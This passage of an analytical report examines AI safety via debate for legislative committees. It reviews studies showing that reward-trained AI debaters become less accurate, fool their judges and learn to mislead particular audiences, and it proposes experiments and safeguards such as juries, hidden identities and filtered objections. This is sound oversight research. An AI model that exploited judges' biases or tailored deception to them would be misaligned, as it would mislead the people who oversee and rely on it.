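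These results make it plausible that a debater would learn in training to find a small group of legislators who reward deception. They don't show that such legislators exist, because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward. The model also had no opponent. A critic who told the campaigners about the missing €170 might lower the proposer's 55% win rate enough to make honesty the better choice.

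Models can also become less honest without knowing anything about their audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write campaign statements from candidates' biographies. Twenty simulated voters with different personalities compared pairs of statements, and the models learned to imitate the one most voters preferred. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the voters thought of each statement. El and Zou then ran the trained models against the originals and used GPT-4o to look for disinformation and populist rhetoric.

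| Model and training | Wins against the original model | Statements with disinformation, before and after | Populist statements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, majority choice | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, majority choice and voters' thoughts | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, majority choice | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, majority choice and voters' thoughts | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

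The paper's summary reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. The relative increases in disinformation, of 22% to 27%, amount to only 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Still, disinformation rose in all four cases, even though the models were told to remain truthful. In a similar experiment with social media posts, disinformation more than doubled for Qwen but fell for Llama, so training on an audience's preferences does not always increase it.

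El and Zou tested real people's reactions only to product descriptions. People preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. It is unknown whether real voters would prefer the campaign statements. The candidates also could not answer each other.

The models did not know who was reading, so they could not tailor statements to individual voters. They learned what pleased a majority and wrote that way for everyone. Hiding legislators' identities from a debater might therefore stop it from targeting individuals but not from becoming less honest in general. Learning to predict voters' thoughts slightly raised both models' win rates against the original. A debater that could tell its listeners apart would need much the same ability to tailor its arguments to them.

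### How much a persuader gains by knowing its audience

Experiments with people suggest that knowing the audience adds little to a model's persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them of an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

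The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. They put each participant's initial view and reasons into the prompt, which is close to recognition. They also trained models on earlier conversations that included this information along with age, party and other personal details. Finally, they used the same information to train a reward model that picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, compared with the 9.4 points by which the average version of the AI shifted opinions. No method added more than 1 point.

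This is the best evidence against a strong incentive to tailor, and it suggests that the 10-point advantage in the committee example may be far too large. But the models were assigned a position to defend, so they could not offer different people different conclusions, as a proposer that chooses its own answer could. The participants were also members of the public, and the models had much less information about them than anyone can find about a legislator.

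*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that other findings conflict. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about the people it was debating, had an 81.7% higher chance of increasing their agreement than human debaters did. That figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the information. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts that result with large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt.

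General training in persuasion made more difference than personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations and had it choose the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn. This made open-weight models 2.32 points more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions.

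The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. They found that models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and some of the methods that produced more information also produced more errors. Rewarding debaters for legislators' approval could therefore make the debaters less accurate even if legislators didn't prefer false claims and debaters gained nothing by tailoring their arguments.

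The same approach can out-persuade skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win cash prizes. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than they did.

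Speed and volume explain most of the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05).

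These results give a debater little reason to find out who is listening, because supplying many facts worked on nearly everyone. The AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts. The AI's advantage was larger, however, among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 for those who knew more) and among those who initially agreed less with the AI's position (8.7 against 3.7), although the second difference may partly reflect that people who already agreed had less room to move toward that position.

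A committee member with time to check four claims would struggle to assess 37, and a debater can exploit that without knowing who she is. In a live debate, though, an opponent could dispute the claims, which nobody did in these conversations, and limits on length would remove much of the AI's advantage. Legislators would also know they were listening to AI, whereas the participants did not know whether their partner was a person.

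The AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The decline would come too late to protect a committee that votes the same week. AI also influenced what people did, at least when little was at stake. It increased donations to a charity by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

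### When online training rewards error

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on online training with the original reward to keep errors from drifting. If that reward favours honesty, a debater that starts to mislead people loses reward, and training corrects it. If legislators' verdicts replace the original reward, the same training can make a debater less honest.

Suppose the developer retrains the proposer after each batch of debates to imitate its winning debates. If honest arguments win with probability *h* and misleading ones with probability *m*, each update multiplies the odds that it argues honestly by *h*/*m*. This ratio is 80/25, or 3.2, before the cautious members and 35/55, or about 0.64, before the campaigners. The table shows what happens to a proposer that starts honest 95% of the time and can tell the two groups apart.

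| Updates | Honest play before cautious members | Honest play before campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 66.5% |
| 7 | Over 99.9% | 44.5% |

After seven updates, the proposer misleads the campaigners more often than not. By then its overall win rate has risen from about 57% to 63%, so a developer who monitored only the verdicts would think the product was improving. Buhl and colleagues want frequent updates because they leave less time for errors to accumulate, but they would also make this shift toward misleading campaigners happen sooner. If the proposer could not tell the groups apart, the ratio would be 57.5/40 and honest play would become more common with both groups.

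Real verdicts would be noisier than these exact probabilities. If two ways of arguing have win rates near 50% that differ by *d*, it takes roughly 2/*d*² debates of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors. That is about 50 debates of each kind for the campaigners' 20-point preference, but 20,000 for a preference of 1 point. Few committees would hold that many. Tailoring gained little in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, though these measured opinions, not wins. If it gains as little before legislators, a debater would learn it very slowly from one parliament's votes. A developer could speed this up by pooling verdicts from many parliaments, or by training a model to imitate legislators, though the second method would also train the debater on the model's mistakes.

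Contract renewals are an even noisier signal, because they also depend on price and reliability. But they can favour misleading products even if no developer trains on legislators' verdicts. If campaigners on several committees keep the adviser that gives them the flat €100 and drop the one that gives the range, the first product will spread.

Online training does not have to reward error. A developer could let legislators hear the debates but have the original training judge score them, which would keep the original incentive, good or bad. Scoring by legislators could even create a better incentive if political stakes led them to check claims that a paid judge would accept unchecked. The effect depends on whether honest arguments win more often than misleading ones before each audience that the debater can recognise.

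### Explaining or exploiting

Some tailoring would help legislators. A proposer could show a former accountant how the €100 to €170 range follows from the scheme's budget, and explain it to a member from a rural district using the example of one house where a heat pump replaces an oil boiler. Both members would learn the same range and the same objection about people who would have bought a heat pump anyway. This is adaptation, because it helps each member reach the belief that the evidence supports. Tailoring becomes exploitation when a debater wins by using a member's wishes, prejudices or lack of time to lead her away from that belief.

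*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an older scheme that divides tailoring into three methods. A message can signal that it is meant for the recipient, give her information about herself, or match its content to the factors that determine her behaviour. A debater who mentions a legislator's district to get her attention does not change the evidence. Matching content to the legislator can help or harm her judgment, depending on whether the debater addresses a gap in her knowledge or something she wants to believe.

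Whether a true statement is exploitative depends partly on what it displaces. If the subsidy would bring 200 jobs to a factory in a member's district, she has good reason to want to know about them before she votes. But if the proposer uses its limited time on the factory so that she never learns how uncertain the cost is, it has exploited her interest in jobs.

In the committee example, adaptation could remove the reward for misleading the campaigners. They side with the honest proposer only 35% of the time, perhaps because they think a range means nobody has done the calculation. If a clearer explanation raised that to 60%, the honest argument would win more often with the campaigners than the misleading one, which wins 55% of the time. A proposer that was honest with everyone would then win 70% of its debates overall, compared with 67.5% if it misled half the committee. But if the campaigners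 reject the range because they want the subsidy to be cheap, a better explanation may not help, and training on their verdicts would still favour the flat €100.

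## How to test for the mismatch and reduce it

When campaigners on the heat-pump committee reject a cost range, an observer can't tell whether they needed a better explanation or wanted a cheaper subsidy. The observer also can't tell whether the debaters have learned to exploit the campaigners. Controlled experiments could answer both questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) called for social scientists to help study the human side of AI alignment, and UK AISI still lists trials of debate with human participants among its research priorities in *Cognitive Science*.

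### The same debaters before four kinds of judge

Researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't, and past policies with measured results would supply them. Suppose another country ran a heat-pump scheme ten years ago, and an evaluation later put its cost at €167 a tonne. The debaters argue over whether it cost more or less than €130, using the documents behind the evaluation with the headline result removed. Legislators will still disagree politically about energy subsidies, but few will remember how a foreign scheme turned out. Before each debate, researchers record the judges' priors by asking how probable they think each answer is. About half the correct answers should be welcome to each party, so that nobody scores well just by voting with their side.

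Crowdworkers, parliamentary staff, former legislators and sitting legislators judge the debates. Former legislators still have their opinions and experience but no longer face voters, so a difference between their verdicts and those of sitting members would suggest that time pressure or political stakes matter. Researchers could test these two causes by giving a random half of the sitting members only ten minutes to judge, and by telling a random half that their verdicts will be published under their names.

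The debaters should prepare some debates after reading that the judge is a paid reader, and others after reading that she is a legislator with a particular party and voting record. Every group of judges evaluates both kinds of debate. The accuracies below are invented.

| Debates prepared for | Judged by crowdworkers | Judged by legislators |
|---|---|---|
| A paid reader | 75% | 65% |
| A legislator | 74% | 55% |

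In the first row, both groups judge the same transcripts, so the 10-point fall comes from the difference between the judges. In the last column, legislators lose another 10 points because the debaters know who is listening and tailor their arguments to them. A trial that only put the debaters before legislators would give the 55% figure but could not separate the two causes.

Some judges should also see only the proposer's answer, with no debate. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) stresses that it is important to test whether an oversight method does better than deferring to the model. If the proposer's answer is right 80% of the time and members who hear the debate are right 75% of the time, members would do better to accept the answer without a debate.

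### What each result would mean

Fact-checkers who don't know the intended audience would count the false statements in each debate and calculate the rate per 100 checkable claims, since a longer debate has more room for errors. They would also record concessions and important omissions.

Neither honest debaters nor those with persistent habits change their claims when only the description of the judge changes. But on questions the training judge got wrong, debaters with persistent habits make many false statements and honest ones make few. Researchers can collect such questions by having the training judge rule on a large set and keeping the ones it gets wrong. If the debaters prove honest, legislators' accuracy could still fall to 65%, but the debaters would not be the cause.

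If debaters make more false statements or stop making concessions when only the description of the audience changes, their policy depends on the audience. Models' outputs vary between runs, so researchers would need to repeat each debate several times and check that changing the description alters the claims more than rerunning the debate does. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work with human subjects on how small changes affect oversight methods.

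A further experiment could show which debating habits sway legislators. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, to make them longer or to add jargon, a logical fallacy or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind. Among 369 paid judges, who each read one debate, these tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

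No single trick had a statistically significant effect. The average effect may also overstate how well tricks work in general, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick persuaded at least one of six model judges and dissuaded none. About 30% of judges correctly identified the side using the trick, and they chose that side less often than other judges (48% against 63%). But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

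Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap could come from speaking order or from differences between the stories, because each story used only one order and each order had only two stories. A test with legislators should run every question in both orders.

### How many legislators the test needs

Suppose crowdworkers are right 75% of the time and researchers want to detect a fall to 65% among legislators. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is

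*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 326

Verdicts from the same member are not independent, because a member who is misled in one debate is more likely to be misled in the next. If each member judges *m* debates and the correlation between a member's results is *ρ*, the total number of judgments has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five debates each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so the test needs about 456 judgments from about 92 members.

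| Debates per member | Judgments needed | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326 | 326 |
| 5 | 456 | 92 |
| 10 | 619 | 62 |
| 20 | 945 | 48 |

Each debate added per member reduces the number of members needed by less, and no number of debates would bring it below 33. Liu and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for a single debate and its questionnaires, so five debates could take each member more than an hour. Recruiting more crowdworkers is an easier way to reduce the number of members needed. With 864 crowdworker verdicts instead of 326, 61 members judging five debates each would be enough.

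Other comparisons need more members. Detecting a 5-point fall from 75% to 70% would take about 350 members in the original design. Comparing members whose verdicts become public with those whose verdicts stay private would take about 92 in each half, if the difference were again between 75% and 65%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had 507 participants, when its planning calculation called for at least 200. Even so, people who started out less confident gained only about 4 points more from debate than the others, which was not a significant difference. The number of questions matters as well, because hundreds of verdicts on four policies provide little evidence about a fifth.

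National legislators will be hard to recruit in these numbers. The survey behind *Life in Congress* reached only 25 House members, while 954 Danish councillors took part in Baekgaard and colleagues' experiments. It is therefore more practical to start with local councillors, and a smaller sample of national legislators could show whether the two groups differ greatly.

### Models that stand in for legislators

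A model that predicted legislators' verdicts accurately would make large tests easy to run. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* aims to build realistic models of human judges for evaluating and training AI systems. The project also moves the same tricks from one side of a debate to the other.

Judges in court have proved hard to represent with one model. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted a separate model to each judge's past decisions and found that a few simple conditions explained a substantial part of them, but each model was much worse at predicting other judges' decisions. Two of the judges disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A model fitted to a few cooperative legislators could be just as wrong about their colleagues. Caution is also warranted because GPT-4o failed to predict people's verdicts from their profiles in the COVID-19 experiment.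 Voting records don't solve the problem, because votes reflect more than beliefs about the facts.

An accurate model of a legislator would also be dangerous, because a developer could train debaters against it and give the debaters thousands of chances to learn what misleads her. A parliament that commissions such models should reserve them for testing and not share them with the developer.

### Training on more kinds of judge

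If a debater trains before many kinds of judge, a trick that works on only one of them earns less reward. This variety helps only when the debater can't tell which judge it faces. Even then, the judges may share a weakness, as Zhou found when a model trained on a panel of three judges became better at fooling a fourth.

The choice of which judges to add also matters. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models without an opponent on school mathematics problems, using a different fixed judge in each run. At the start, Wang set each judge's standard so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows how often three judges of similar size accepted wrong answers from the smallest model.

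| Judge | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally harder to fool. But the Llama and OLMo judges began with nearly the same ability and ended 13 points apart, so a test before training can't fully predict how easily a judge will be fooled. The judge that was hardest to fool also came from the same family as the model it was judging, which may have affected the result. Adding judges for variety could make training worse if the new ones are easy to fool.

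A developer could also train on whichever group the debaters serve worst, but the result depends heavily on how "worst served" is defined. In the earlier committee example, honest arguments win 80% of the time before cautious members and 35% before campaigners, while misleading ones win 25% and 55%. Suppose the proposer can't tell the groups apart, and the developer tries to maximize the lower of its two win rates. If the proposer is honest in a share *x* of debates, it wins 25 + 55*x* percent before cautious members and 55 − 20*x* percent before campaigners. The best value of *x* is 0.4, where both rates equal 47%. The proposer would then mislead people in 60% of its debates, whereas training on the average would have kept it honest.

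Developers should define the worst-served group as the one that reaches the fewest correct verdicts, not the one that is hardest to persuade. They can measure this only on questions with known answers. Training debaters by rewarding correct verdicts may also work poorly, since DeepMind's critics improved only slowly under that reward. It may be more practical to train several versions on different judges and keep the one with which the worst-served group judges most accurately.

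### Juries and shared mistakes

A jury of several people judging the same debate can outvote one member's mistake. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes juries as a partial remedy for debaters that steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. He expects juries to help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that a jury can amplify a bias its members share.

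Suppose each of 11 jurors is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, but only 40% of the time on questions that touch a bias they all share. If their remaining errors are independent, a majority vote is right 98.8% of the time on ordinary questions, 19 points better than a single juror, but only 24.7% of the time on the others, 15 points worse. The jury is more accurate overall until debaters can steer about 55% of debates to the shared bias. A trial on ordinary questions would make the jury look almost infallible because it would not test that bias. Irving draws the same distinction between the questions people normally receive and those that trained debaters put to them.

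Model juries have shown some of this pattern. Carro and colleagues assigned model judges correct or mistaken beliefs and had them discuss each debate. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models and given different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but the drop was not significant. Forcing panels of three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Larger panels did no better than smaller ones.

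Copies of the same model also tended to conform. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the correct general belief gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the mistaken belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In the mixed panels of seven, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. But the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so the benefit could come from either. The debaters also argued fixed statements, so they could not search for a bias the jurors shared. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that letting debaters search for one is the harder test.

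Among human judges, majority votes were more accurate after a debate than before it, but discussion added no measurable improvement. A parliament would therefore do better to collect private verdicts before members talk with each other. It should also choose jurors from several parties and from outside politics, because members of one party are likely to make the same mistakes. Even jurors from different backgrounds may err in the same direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer.

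When jurors give numbers instead of votes, the method of combining them matters too. If 20 members estimate €130 a tonne and one answers €10,000, the average rises to €600. *RoPoLL* shows that one corrupted judge can shift a simple average of model judges by any amount, and proposes an average that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. A median would give a committee similar protection, but neither method helps if most members share the same bias.

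### Finding the facts before voting

A committee could settle the factual question before it discusses the vote. A small panel of staff, or of members from several parties, would hear the debate and publish a finding such as "€100 to €170 a tonne, most likely near €140". Other members could then vote against the subsidy without having to deny the finding. An unwelcome conclusion would do the panel's members less political harm, because it would not commit them to a vote.

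Little direct evidence supports this arrangement. The Danish councillors misread evidence that went against their views even on purely factual questions, so separating facts from votes would not remove the effect of prior beliefs. A panel of nonpartisan staff might judge more evenly, and Camp and colleagues' experiment suggests that legislators take such staff seriously.

A checklist might also help. For each claim, the panel could write down which document supports it and whether the other side has answered it. In the detective experiment, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists partly for this reason. But careful judges may be more likely to mention physical evidence, and nobody has shown that telling people to look for it would make them more accurate.

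The panel should also be free to report that the debate did not settle the question. In Carro and colleagues' pooled results, 61.3% of people who had judged a debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident afterwards. Raising the threshold to 85% improved accuracy by only one more percentage point and left just 27.6% of the judgments. A panel that waited for that much confidence would often have no verdict to report, and confidence may be a poorer guide to accuracy among politicians with firm opinions.

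Separation can also fail because members can predict how a finding will affect the vote. If everyone expects the committee to approve the subsidy at any cost below €120, a finding of €115 amounts to a yes vote, and parties will fight over who sits on the panel. The debaters would also have fewer people to persuade.

### Hiding who is listening

The committee could keep members' names, parties and districts from the debaters. Hiding identities doesn't have to be perfect, because with the win rates in the earlier example, a proposer gains by tailoring its arguments only if it guesses a member's group correctly more than about 73% of the time. A clerk could also rewrite members' questions in neutral language, and the debaters could finish their main arguments before learning who will judge them.

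Researchers can test whether rewriting members' questions hides which group each member belongs to by asking a separate model to guess the group from the rewritten questions. If the model is right 85% of the time, the debaters can probably guess too. A low score is weaker evidence that they can't, because they may pick up clues that the other model misses. Even if a parliament hides which member is listening, a question about a pending subsidy bill may reveal that the audience is made up of legislators.

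Concealment also doesn't prevent tricks that work on everyone, such as those in the detective experiment. And if a debater doesn't know that a member is a former accountant, it can't explain the estimate in the way she would find clearest. Staff, or a separate system with no stake in the verdict, could give members that help instead.

### Keeping legislators' verdicts out of training

If the debaters never find out how legislators voted, they can't use those votes to learn which members reward a misleading answer. A contract could forbid the developer to train on members' verdicts, ratings or messages. It would also have to forbid using them to choose between versions of the product, and the parliament would need to base renewal on accuracy tests, not members' satisfaction.

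This conflicts with the UK AI Security Institute's safety case, which relies on online training. A developer can partly resolve the conflict by having the original judge score debates on the same topics as the committee's, so that training continues to cover new questions. But the debaters will then keep learning to exploit any weaknesses that judge has.

Online training suits only the low-stakes settings that Buhl and colleagues have in mind. It can't protect a single large decision, because training after the vote can't recover the €500 million.

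### An answer and checked objections

The committee could also drop the live debate. Members would receive the proposer's first answer, which debate training is meant to improve, and any objections that staff have verified. Staff would use the critic to find possible flaws, but its unfounded objections would not reach members. This would be closer to the developers' plan, which is to discard the critic once training ends.

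Suppose the critic raises ten objections to the cost estimate, two of them valid, and staff classify each one correctly 90% of the time. On average, staff would forward 1.8 valid objections and 0.8 false ones to members. About 69% of the objections members received would be valid, compared with 20% of those the critic raised. Members with time to check four objections could examine all the ones they received.

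The amount of filtering needed depends on the critic and the subject. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, fabricated objections were rare on grid puzzles, at 0.8% to 1.7%, but reached 3.0% to 10.7% on programming problems. With the weakest pair of models, they made up 45% of the critic's errors. Those critics had not been trained to win, and the DeepMind critic's invented quotations suggest that a critic trained to win could be worse. However, judges in the same experiments did about as well with a single critique as with a full debate, so members might lose little by missing the later rounds.

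The proposer should still be able to answer the objections in writing, because a short reply may expose mistakes by staff. The greater risk is that staff reject a valid objection and members never learn of it. In the example, this happens to one valid objection in ten. Publishing the rejected objections with the reasons for rejecting them would let a suspicious member or the opposition's experts check the staff's work.

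Some objections can't be verified before the vote. Staff can confirm that the two-in-five figure comes from a scheme open to every household, but they can't determine how many low-income buyers would have bought a heat pump without the new grant. Staff would have to pass that objection on as unresolved, and members would judge it by the same prior beliefs and political interests they would bring to a live debate.
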